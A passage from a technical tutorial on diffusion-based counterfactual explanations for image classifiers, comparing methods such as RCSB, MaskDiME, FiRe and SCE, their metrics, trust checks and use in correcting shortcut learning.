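$$\hat x = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is much faster but less accurate when there is a lot of noise. If the prediction for a pixel is off by 0.1, the estimate is off by 0.075 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, but by 0.49 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$.

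### Why a spread-out edit explains little

The added noise covers the whole photograph, so the model redraws all of it. The classifier's gradient is also rarely zero at any pixel, so each step changes nearly every pixel. DiME's objective penalises distance from the query image, which discourages irrelevant changes but does not prevent them.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul by changing the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The classifier changed its answer, but we can't tell from the picture which of these changes was responsible.

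The danger is confirmation bias. Suppose the classifier's answer flips when the score for "bulbul" rises by at least 5, and the new head adds 1, the new feathers 1 and the altered branch 4. A viewer who expects the classifier to look at birds will notice the head and feathers and accept them as the explanation, although together they add only 2 and would not have flipped the answer.

Sobieski and colleagues say that an unconstrained edit allows no definite conclusions about the classifier. That claim is a little too strong, because a user can still undo parts of the edit one at a time, as with a pertinent negative, though this takes extra work.

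### RCSB chooses the region first

The method of Sobieski and colleagues, called RCSB, may only change pixels inside a region that is fixed before the edit begins. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for kept pixels, the counterfactual $x'$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x') = y' \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \odot x' = m \odot x$$

The user can paint the region by hand or have a segmentation model outline an object from a word such as "lemon". RCSB can also select the region automatically with Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that averages gradients along a path of images to score each pixel. In a photograph of a squirrel, the highest-scoring 5% of pixels were scattered specks. RCSB therefore adds up the scores in square cells, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps the highest-scoring cells. The 5% region then covered the squirrel's head.

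RCSB fills the region with a Schrödinger bridge, a random process that turns one collection of images into another by a path close to the shortest. This bridge turns photographs with holes into complete ones, and its network was trained on pairs of the two. It starts with noise only in the hole, whereas an ordinary diffusion model starts with noise everywhere. The classifier therefore receives the rest of the photograph intact at every step and gives more useful gradients.

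The edit works like this:

1. Mix noise into the region. At a starting level of 0.6, the region is 60% noise and 40% original.
2. Estimate the clean image in one step.
3. Run the classifier on the estimate and compute the gradient of the new class's log-probability.
4. Smooth the gradient with the Adam update rule and divide it by the length of the first gradient.
5. Add the gradient, times the guidance scale, to the current image, then move the image towards the clean estimate.
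6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for 100 steps in total.

The published pseudocode does not restore the pixels outside the region, and the gradient in step 5 covers the whole image. A new implementation should copy these pixels back from the query image and then check the class again.

### From zebra to sorrel

The main tests used ImageNet photographs of three pairs of similar animals and a ResNet-50. For each pair, Sobieski and colleagues took about 2,000 correctly classified images and tried to turn each animal into the other. They used these measures, besides the flip rate:

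- FID, the distance from real images, is too kind to small edits, because most pixels come straight from the real photographs. sFID therefore splits the images into groups and compares the counterfactuals from one group with the photographs in another. Lower is better for both.
- S³ is the similarity between the query image and the counterfactual in the features of a self-supervised network. The maximum is 1.
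- COUT measures how few pixels the class change needs. It copies the changed pixels into the query image, the most strongly changed first, and subtracts the old class's average probability along the way from the new class's. The maximum is again 1.

The COUT formula in the 2024 preprint has a minus sign where the average of neighbouring steps should have a plus. With the minus sign, the intermediate steps cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on how many pixels the change requires.

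The table gives the results for zebras and sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses. ACE makes an adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to make it realistic. DVCE also follows the gradients of a second classifier that resists adversarial changes. Guo and colleagues added MaskDiME in 2026, using the same evaluation protocol.

| Method | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
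| ACE (ℓ2 version) | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| LDCE (class version) | 84.2 | 107.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| RCSB, 20% | 9.5 | 17.4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| RCSB, 30% | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |

RCSB also flipped the classifier's prediction for nearly every image in the other two pairs. Its clearest improvement is in COUT, which is negative here for all three older methods.

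Restricting the edit to a small region itself lowers FID. When only a tenth of a picture can change, the other nine tenths are still a real photograph, which lowers even sFID. RCSB's own FID rises with the size of the region, but size doesn't fully explain its results. Sobieski and colleagues combined the same guidance and automatic regions with DDRM, an inpainting method based on an ordinary diffusion model. This combination flipped 99.6% of the images, but its FID was 42.5. So the guidance and the region seem to account for the flips, and the bridge for much of the realism.

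RCSB needs gradient access. Sobieski and colleagues also show examples for vision transformers and CLIP, but measure flip rates only for the ResNet-50.

### MaskDiME moves the region during the edit

A fixed region may be wrong for a change such as a smile, which can involve the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth. MaskDiME therefore chooses the region anew at every step. It uses existing diffusion models without further training:

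1. Add noise to the query image up to step 60 of 200.
2. Compute the classification gradient on the current clean estimate, which at first is the query image itself.
3. Mark the pixels with the largest gradients, 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for most other tasks, and enlarge the marked area slightly.
4. Take a guided denoising step inside this area. Outside it, use the query image with the amount of noise that belongs to the next step.
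5. Estimate the clean image in one step, but keep the result only in a smaller area, usually the half of the marked pixels with the largest gradients. Everywhere else, use the query image.
6. Return to step 2 with the new estimate.

With $\tilde z_{t-1}$ for the noisy query image and $m_t$ for a mask that is 1 for kept pixels, step 4 is:

$$z_{t-1} = (1-m_t)\odot z_{t-1}^{\text{guided}} + m_t \odot \tilde z_{t-1}$$

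As the estimate approaches the new class, the classification gradient shrinks, and the terms that keep the image close to the original begin to dominate. The smaller area in step 5 delays this because the classifier receives only part of the edit, so its gradient stays strong for longer.

The final edit can cover much more than 5% of the image. Enlarging a single marked pixel with a 5 by 5 square turns it into 25 pixels, so scattered marks can grow to cover much of the image. The size to report is the number of changed pixels in the final image.

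Guo and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on face photographs from CelebA. With a guidance scale of 1 and no mask, the one-step estimate gave a flip rate of 55.2% and an FID of 95.8. Raising the scale to 8 flipped every image, but the FID was still 15.9. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.2, and the moving mask lowered it to 0.7.

On ImageNet, the order is reversed, and RCSB's images are more realistic than MaskDiME's as measured by FID. Guo and colleagues attribute MaskDiME's higher FID to the large number of classes, but RCSB was tested on the same classes. A more likely reason, which they list among MaskDiME's limitations, is that the gradients on ImageNet are noisy and can put the mask in the wrong place.

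### FiRe stays at one noise level

A diffusion model can make large changes with a lot of noise but can't confine them well, and with little noise it may be unable to make the change at all. *FiRe*, published in August 2026, therefore uses a single intermediate noise level. It mixes 60% of the query image with 40% noise, then adjusts this same noisy image up to 15 times.

After each adjustment, a network called Pixel Mean Flow turns the noisy image into a clean one in a single pass, and the classifier's gradient on the clean image guides the next adjustment. FiRe keeps track of two areas. The first contains every region selected so far, so later adjustments can build on earlier ones. The second contains only the current region, with soft edges, and determines which changes are visible in the clean image. FiRe stops when the new class's probability reaches 0.85.

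The strength of adjustment $k$, counted from 0, depends on the current probability $p$ of the new class:

$$\eta_k = \eta\,\frac{k}{14}\cdot\frac{0.85-p}{0.85}$$

The first adjustment is an exception, with a fixed strength of $0.3\eta$. The second can reach only $0.07\eta$, and no adjustment before the sixth can exceed the first. The guidance therefore doesn't simply increase over time, although the paper's description suggests that it does.

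The noise level affects both how often the edit flips the classifier's decision and how realistic the images look. In a test on smiles, a level of 0.2 flipped the decision for only 87.3% of the images. Levels of 0.4 and 0.8 both flipped 99.9%, but the FID (lower is better) rose from 1.98 at 0.4 to 12.6 at 0.8. Stopping early made the images more realistic, since the FID was 3.47 without it.

### Results on faces

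The next table compares the methods on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger, sharper face photographs. The task was to add or remove a smile. The two newest papers follow ACE's protocol and take many of the older figures from earlier papers. The "Attributes changed" column gives the average number of facial attributes, such as hair colour, that changed.

| Method | Access | FID | Attributes changed | COUT | Flip rate |
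|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradient | 18.1 | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| ACE (ℓ1 version) | Gradient | 3.2 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| LDCE (text version) | Gradient | 13.6 | 2.44 | 0.34 | – |
| TIME | Query-only | 11.0 | 2.97 | 0.63 | 97.1% |
| RCSB | Gradient | 3.0 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | Gradient | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | Gradient | 2.0 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

The methods have similar flip rates, and these rates don't measure whether the changes are meaningful. In Bender and Morik's tests, where a second classifier had to agree, DiME scored only 20%. COUT also rewards a very confident new prediction, so FiRe's COUT is lower partly because it stops early.

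FiRe's main advantage is speed. It made 1,000 counterfactuals for the smaller CelebA photographs in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. In a separate test, MaskDiME was over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, and needed about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB.

But FiRe needs a new Pixel Mean Flow network for each collection of images, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 images, so it takes roughly 96,000 images to make up for the training time. For fewer images, MaskDiME is the better choice if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

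Both methods also work outside portraits. MaskDiME changed every decision a driving classifier made on street scenes, for example by altering the colour of a traffic light. FiRe removed pacemakers from chest X-rays with a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME. FiRe's published tests don't include ImageNet, so they don't show how well it works with a thousand classes.

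### Fixed or adaptive regions

A fixed region suits a user who already has a hypothesis. In one example, Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the lemons in a photograph that also contained other fruit. Making the lemons more orange was enough to change the classifier's prediction to "orange". In another photograph, turning one of two cucumbers into a zucchini changed the prediction, although the other cucumber remained.

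Such a test shows that changing the region is sufficient to change the prediction, but not that the classifier relied on this region for its original prediction. Changing other regions may work as well. RCSB turned one cat into a "tiger" by changing only its paws, and also by changing only its snout.

Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB with randomly assigned brush-stroke masks covering 10% to 20% of each image. It flipped the classifier's prediction for 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel images and about 97% of the images in the other two class pairs. They present this as evidence of the method's versatility. It also means that a flip in the user's chosen region is weak evidence for a hypothesis, since a random region would probably have flipped the prediction too. Letting the user choose the region can therefore reintroduce confirmation bias.

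A better test compares the chosen region with several others of the same size, at the same guidance scale. If editing any of them changes the classifier's prediction, the user can lower the scale until some edits fail. The hypothesis gains support if editing the chosen region still changes the prediction when editing most of the others doesn't. It also helps to write down the region and the alternative class before running the method, and to report the failures.

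An adaptive region requires no hypothesis, so it can reveal something the user hadn't thought of. But what the user sees then depends on how the method selects the region. The gradient marks the pixels where a small change would most increase the new class's score, which may not be the pixels that supported the original prediction. Each mask also depends on earlier edits, so the search may end at whichever change most easily produces the new class.

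RCSB's automatic region lies between the two, because it comes from the classifier's saliency map but stays fixed during the edit. Sobieski and colleagues compared 11 saliency methods for choosing the region, and the plain gradient gave the highest flip rate (98.4%) but the worst FID (15.2).

The two kinds of region work well in sequence. A user can run MaskDiME or FiRe on some images, note which parts the edits keep changing, and then test those parts as fixed regions on new images.

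### LDCE and TIME

LDCE, by Farid and colleagues (2023), guides a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in an autoencoder's latent codes instead of in pixels. LDCE decodes the latent code at each step to compute the classifier's gradient. One version conditions the diffusion model on class labels and the other on text. On the ImageNet pairs, the class version flipped the classifier's prediction for between 88% and 100% of the images. However, its S³ was at most 0.78, so it changed the images more than RCSB did.

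TIME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) is the only method in the table of face results that works with query-only access. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and learns an artificial word for each class from images that the classifier has labelled. It then redraws the query image using the word for the other class. On faces, it changed the classifier's answer in 97.1% of cases for smile and 89.9% for age. On street scenes, its flip rate was 81.8% and its FID was 51.5, compared with 100% and 3.2 for MaskDiME.

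TIME does not use the classifier's gradient to make its edits, so the edits show what distinguishes the two groups of labelled images. Some of these differences may not affect the classifier's output, as with the prototype search without a hinge loss.

Sobieski and colleagues have another objection to large general models. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images, while an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million. The edit may therefore contain features absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier's response to them is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. The researchers prefer a generator trained on the classifier's own data, but such a generator may share the classifier's biases, as an inpainter can.

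### C-VCE explains a different model

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes C-VCE, a method that builds a classifier into the diffusion model. A layer in the middle of the denoising network predicts concepts such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses these predictions to remove the noise. To make a counterfactual, the user overwrites a prediction, for instance changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.

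A mask based on gradients limits where the change can appear. Outside the marked area, C-VCE replaces the predicted noise with

$$\frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

which is exactly the noise that separates the current image from the query image. Removing it leads back to the original. In C-VCE, $x$ and $z_t$ are latent codes, so the decoder can still alter pixels outside the area.

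On CelebA, C-VCE changed the pixels about 31% less than L-DVCE, a latent version of DVCE. The flip rate, as judged by a separate classifier, was 97.9% for C-VCE and 99.8% for L-DVCE. The paper is inconsistent about whether the mask depends on an external classifier. Its abstract presents the method as an alternative to relying on one, but according to the caption of its overview figure, an external classifier supplies the gradients.

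The counterfactuals show what C-VCE's own network associates with a concept. They don't explain a user's existing black-box classifier, which may recognise smiles differently.

When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, L-DVCE changed the external classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. They consider C-VCE's low rate an advantage, because bearded women are rare in the training data and L-DVCE's pictures looked pasted together. But someone examining the external classifier would want to know that a pasted beard is enough to change its prediction, and C-VCE's results don't show this. C-VCE therefore suits users who can adopt its network as their classifier, or who want to study associations in a collection of images.

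### Settings and failures

For RCSB, Sobieski and colleagues got the best-looking results with regions of 10% to 15% of the image, cells of 8 to 16 pixels, a starting noise level of 0.3 to 0.6 and a guidance scale of 2 to 3. This guidance range applies only to RCSB, because each method normalises its gradients differently. MaskDiME, for example, uses guidance scales from 6.5 to 14.

When an edit fails, enlarging the region is usually a better first step than strengthening the guidance. With a 10% region, raising RCSB's guidance scale from 3 to 4 increased the flip rate on zebras and sorrels by only one or two percentage points. A 15% region at a scale of 3 flipped about 99% of the images. Stronger guidance can also ruin the picture, as in L-DVCE's edits, where smiles turned into glowing teeth and then into white patches.

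| Problem | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Region too small | The class doesn't change, or a tiny area fills with an exaggerated texture | Enlarge the region in steps of 5% of the image, or include the whole object part |
| Region too large for the model | Blurred or implausible content; RCSB's bridge learned from holes of 20% to 30% and struggles from about 40% | Split the object into parts and test them separately |
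| Guidance too strong | Glowing colours, white patches, repeated textures | Lower the scale, or stop as soon as the new class has a clear lead |
| Too much starting noise | The pose or the shape of the object changes when only a colour or texture should | Start at a lower noise level |
| Visible seams | A hard line or a jump in brightness at the edge of the region | Soften the edge over a few pixels, then check the class again |
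| Edits outside the mask | Subtracting the query image from the result leaves more than zero outside the region | Copy the original pixels back and check the class again; if it reverts, count the edit as a failure |

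## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

A counterfactual can look convincing and still misrepresent the classifier. Some checks take seconds and one requires training a new classifier, so it makes sense to start with the easiest and stop when a failure rules the explanation out.

### Six checks in order of effort

The changed image must change the classifier's prediction in the form people will see. To check this, the user saves it as an ordinary image file, reloads it, runs it through the classifier, and notes the new class and how far its score exceeds the old one's. Retouching the image after the classifier has accepted it can undo the flip. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a method for scans, and its published pseudo-code smooths the changed patch after the classifier has accepted it, then returns the result without another query.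 In region swapping, the pasted composite never goes through the classifier. If the saved image reverts to the old class, it isn't a counterfactual, and the attempt counts as a failure in the flip rate.

The change should also be small and legible. Subtracting the query image from the result shows how many pixels changed and how far each one moved. The user can then show both images to someone who doesn't know the classes and ask what is different. If that person sees no difference, the change may be adversarial. If they list five differences, the explanation doesn't single out a cause. Bender and colleagues measure the second problem with a list $\Delta$ of how much each attribute changed, such as smile or hair colour:

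$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

The average leaves out the largest change. If the smile changes by 4 and four other attributes change by 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the sparsity is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. If all five change equally, the sparsity is 0.

To check realism, the user can mix the counterfactual image with real photographs of the new class and ask someone to pick it out. For large sets of images, the FID gives a rough measure of realism, while the reconstruction scores IM1 and IM2 can favour bad images. Failing this check is less serious than failing the others because the classifier did respond to the unrealistic image, though it may respond differently to the kind of images it was trained on.

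A single run gives little evidence of stability, so the next step is to repeat the search with about five random seeds and then vary one setting at a time. If each run changes something different, the explanation mostly reflects the search. If the same two changes keep recurring, the classifier's output may depend on each of them separately, and the explanation should include both. Agreement between runs isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy. On face photographs with a planted shortcut, Bender and colleagues found that two runs of DiME changed practically the same attributes, yet a second classifier confirmed only 12.4% of DiME's class changes.

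Randomising the classifier's weights, a check taken from research on saliency maps, tests whether the explanation depends on what the classifier has learned. The user replaces the weights in a copy of the classifier with random numbers, then runs the same method on the same image with the same seed and generator. A random network may give nearly every image the same class. If so, it helps to use its second-ranked class as the target or to randomise only the last layers. If the explanation hardly changes, it comes from the image, the segmentation or the generator. Passing this check is much less conclusive than failing it, because adversarial noise also depends on the weights and can pass too. Bender and colleagues don't include this check among their measures.

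The most demanding check is to plant a shortcut, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but has nothing to do with it:

1. Add an irrelevant mark, such as a coloured dot in the corner, to most of the training images of one class, and train a copy of the classifier on them.
2. Add and remove the mark by hand in new images, to confirm that this classifier relies on it.
3. Run the explanation method exactly as on the real classifier.
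4. Count how often it adds or removes the mark.

An explanation method can be tested on a classifier trained to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a dot added to images of dogs. If the method reshapes a dog's ears and leaves the dot alone, it would probably miss a real shortcut too. Finding the dot is weaker evidence that the method can be trusted, because the same method may overlook a shortcut that affects the whole picture, such as brightness. It is better to plant both a local shortcut and one that affects the whole picture.

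### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An image can pass several of these checks and still be an adversarial example, since counterfactual and adversarial searches both look for the smallest change that flips the class. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why the same computation produces a useful sentence for a loan applicant but meaningless noise for the user of an image classifier.

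Wachter and colleagues had blamed unsuitable distance measures and images that don't describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Concentrating the change in fewer pixels doesn't make it an explanation, because altering a single pixel can fool a network. Adversarial images are also possible in the real world, since they can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

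According to Browne and Swift, the difference lies in what the inputs mean. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel tells nobody anything useful. A useful explanation would have to change something meaningful inside the network. In their hypothetical example, a hidden neuron responds to hubcaps. The network classifies the image as "building" at the neuron's actual value of 0.32, but would classify it as "car" at 0.87. They doubted that researchers could reliably find what neurons mean, because some respond to unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

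Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same mathematical object. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals, because for any 3 there is a similar-looking 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. Freiesleben also doubts that the difference is whether the inputs are meaningful, because people can attack a loan program too. For example, an applicant might get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

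Image classes lie far apart, so the nearest input that the classifier labels differently is probably unlike anything in the training data. The search for a counterfactual therefore mostly finds misclassified inputs.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. It also derives upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

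Freiesleben's distinction is sound as a definition, but it doesn't separate useful explanations from useless ones. Suppose a classifier has learned that photographs of smiling people carry a copyright tag. Removing the tag changes the classifier's answer to "not smiling", although the person still smiles. The new answer is wrong, so the image counts as adversarial, yet an engineer can see from it exactly what to fix. Oueslati and colleagues dismiss adversarial changes because they exploit a model's weaknesses instead of altering concepts that people understand, but removing the tag does both.

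An explanation is more trustworthy if a person can recognise the change and the classifier responds to it in other images. The user can test the classifier's response by making the same change in perhaps 20 other photographs. Removing a tag, for example, should flip the prediction for many of them, while adding noise fitted to one image usually won't.

### Testing the change on a second classifier

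Bender and colleagues automate part of this test with a second classifier, as Bender and Morik later did for DiDAE. They train this copy to imitate the original's predictions, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate measures what share of the image edits that change the original's prediction also change the copy's.

The test result depends on how the second classifier is trained. A copy trained on the original's answers will probably learn to rely on the copyright tag as well. A classifier trained separately on correct labels, such as the oracle of Hvilshøj and colleagues, may not rely on the tag, especially if its training images don't have one. An explanation that correctly points to the tag would then fail the test.

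The non-adversarial rate covers only the images that flipped, so a method can score well by succeeding rarely. Multiplying it by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that produced a confirmed counterfactual. These are the products for the 2025 experiments, which compared three earlier diffusion methods with SCE, the researchers' own:

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
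| Smile | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smile with a planted tag, ResNet-18 | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Smile with a planted tag, vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Synthetic squares | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 16% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

SCE comes first in five of the six tasks by this measure but last on ordinary smiles, where it flipped only 81% of the images. Bender and colleagues write that SCE also has the highest non-adversarial rate in five tasks, but their results show only four. ACE has a higher rate on smiles, and its rate on the squares is 100%, although it flipped only 3.4% of them.

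The figures also depend on the set-up. Bender and Morik later reported 20% for DiME on blond hair, compared with the earlier 59%, although both papers used a ResNet-18.

As with the oracle score, a faithful explanation can fail this test. Suppose a classifier has accidentally learned to treat reflections in glasses as a sign of smiling. A counterfactual that removes the reflection correctly explains this classifier, but a copy may not have learned the same association. A failure therefore means that the change is either adversarial or specific to this classifier. Removing reflections from other photographs would help distinguish these two cases.

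Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation can be trusted either. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further from the decision boundary transfer better between models, so a method can raise its score by making stronger changes. The test may also favour SCE, because SCE searches with a copy trained to imitate the original classifier.

### Realism against faithfulness

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* points out that methods that use a generator explain one black box with another. A change in the counterfactual image may reflect the classifier, what the generator has learned about normal images, or a flaw in the search.

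A strong generator can add features that the classifier doesn't use. When it has to make a healthy scan look diseased, it may draw a complete tumour with surrounding swelling, even if the classifier responds only to one bright spot. It can also hide the flaw in the classifier that the user is looking for. Chowdhury and colleagues write that diffusion methods focused on realism often give explanations that don't match how the model makes decisions.

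On the synthetic squares, some counterfactual methods failed to reveal which feature the classifier relied on. Each image contains a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, but the background's brightness usually correlates with it. Because the background is much larger, the classifier learned to rely on it. Bender and colleagues measured how often the counterfactuals changed the dominant feature, relative to how often that feature really dominated, so the ideal score is 100%. DiME scored 0%, even though it changed the predicted class of almost a third of the images. FastDiME scored 7%, ACE 37% and SCE 104%.

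The medical paper's alternative doesn't use a generator. It runs ReX on scans that the classifier labels as diseased and stores the pixels that are sufficient for that classification. For a scan classified as healthy, it finds the most similar diseased scan and places a small rectangle on the healthy scan at the position of the abnormality. It then moves the pixel values in the rectangle step by step towards the stored values, and enlarges the rectangle if the class doesn't change.

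In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, region replacement produced images closer to the originals than generative methods did. But it copies pixel values, not shapes, so the replaced region may look nothing like a tumour. Its developers accept this because they think an audit should expose a classifier that reports a tumour after a medically meaningless change.

There are good arguments for making edits realistic, first because a classifier's output on an impossible image may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Second, the real classifier has to change its output, so the generator can't fake that change. The generator can only obscure which part of the edit caused it, and the user can find that out by undoing parts of the edit or restricting the region. These arguments fail if the generator can't draw the feature that the classifier relies on, like the metal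 marker in the X-ray example, so an audit should also include a method without a generator.

### How SCE tries to meet three requirements

Bender and colleagues start from a list that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems, and adapt three of its requirements:

- Fidelity means that the explanation correctly describes the classifier. The change must be plausible, and the classifier must respond to it strongly, not just because of a small local fluctuation.
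- Understandability means that only a few recognisable features change.
- Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. If a classifier has several reasons for its answer, the user should see several counterfactuals.

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), works as follows:

1. Train a smoother copy of the classifier on its own answers, using blended images, adversarial changes and softened labels.
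2. Add noise to the query image, remove it with a diffusion model, and follow the copy's gradient back through that model to change the image.
3. After each step, restore the original pixels in regions that don't need to change.
4. Stop when the original classifier's score passes the target.
5. Start again for another counterfactual, but block the changes that earlier ones used.
6. Group similar changes across the whole dataset and rank the groups by the size of the change.

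SCE usually finds one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. For one smiling face, one counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up, and another outlined the face in black without changing the mouth. For blond hair, SCE either darkened the hair or changed features associated with gender, which suggests that the classifier used gender as a clue.

Bender and colleagues tested their method on the squares with one part switched off at a time. Without the smooth copy, the method flipped only 2% of the images. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Blocking earlier changes made the counterfactuals much more varied, but did little to help repair the classifier, as described next. There is no such breakdown for faces or tissue, where each part may matter more or less.

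### Finding and correcting shortcuts

Researchers often call a classifier that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. Bender and colleagues used counterfactuals to repair such classifiers, with a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. Generate counterfactuals for the classifier.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person, whether the true class has really changed.
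3. Add the images to the training data with the teacher's labels.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if it still relies on the shortcut.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains why this works. The useful counterfactuals are the false ones, which change the classifier's answer but not the true class. In the copyright tag example, these are smiling faces without a tag, which are rare in the training data. Adding them weakens the link between tag and smile. A counterfactual that removes both the tag and the smile only adds to a group that is already large.

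*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives a similar example without a planted mark. Blond men are rare in the CelebA photographs, so a classifier of hair colour learns to use gender, and generated pictures of blond men can make up for the shortage. The teacher needs to know the subject but needs no expertise in machine learning.

Bender and colleagues measured the repair on test images without the planted link:

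$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

The gain is the relative reduction in error rate, so a fall from 20% to 8% is a gain of 60%. The researchers added the copyright tag to face photographs so that it correlated with smiling. The tissue images came from two hospitals, one supplying all the malignant samples and the other all the benign ones, so the classifier could use signs of the hospital to tell them apart.

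| Shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Copyright tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Background of the squares | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

Using SCE's counterfactuals cut the ResNet's errors on faces by about 70% and the transformer's by about 31%. The improvement was smallest on the tissue images, the task closest to real use. SCE was less than six points ahead of FastDiME on that task, although Bender and colleagues write that it leads by a wide margin everywhere. On the squares, SCE still achieved a gain of 89.9% without the step that blocks earlier changes.

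The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true answers. This makes the test reproducible, and explanations score higher if they help fix the classifier than if they merely match a person's expectations. But a pathologist could mislabel an altered tissue image, so the gains may be smaller with human teachers.

Finding planted shortcuts also doesn't show that a method can find unknown ones. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, come closer to showing this with an extended version of DiDAE. They examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on ImageNet, using a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's codes that represent visual concepts. The most active direction was "trains", which doesn't distinguish the two classes, so they instead ranked the directions by how often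 an edit along each one flipped the real classifier's prediction.

Graffiti and rail tracks were near the top. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the rail tracks were a new finding. The images also showed that the automatic label "tracks" was too broad, because the direction stood for a central view along a track into the distance rather than for rails anywhere in the picture. After one round of CFKD, the accuracy averaged over trains with and without such a view rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This cut the error rate by 21.6%, but added less than one percentage point of accuracy because the classifier was already good.

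### Holding spurious features fixed

In July 2025, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep shortcuts out of the counterfactual. Their method, CECAS, uses a variational autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the true class, and spurious ones, which only go with it. A helper network learns to predict the class from the spurious factors alone. The search then minimises

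$$L(F(x'), y') + \alpha\, L_S(z, z')$$

Here $F$ is a diffusion model followed by the classifier, and $L$ falls as the classifier's output approaches the new class $y'$. $L_S$ penalises any difference between $z$ and $z'$, the helper network's outputs for the original and changed images. A final inpainting step restores parts of the image that didn't need to change.

Qiao and colleagues grant that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but consider it unhelpful to change them. In their example, changing the shape of a traffic sign tells the user less than changing what is on it. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what would have to change in the real world. But an engineer looking for flaws needs to know if the classifier relies on the sign's shape, and the penalty makes the search less likely to reveal it.

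The separation can also fail if nearly every smiling face in the data has a copyright tag, because the data alone can't show which of the two is causal. CECAS users should compare the results with and without the penalty. If flips are much rarer with the penalty, the classifier probably relies on something the penalty protects.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

The bird studies tested whether explanations help people learn species. Other studies test whether they help people understand the classifier better, which is closer to what an engineer or auditor needs.

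*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactuals with a very simple alternative. The researchers generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape correlate with the class as well. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

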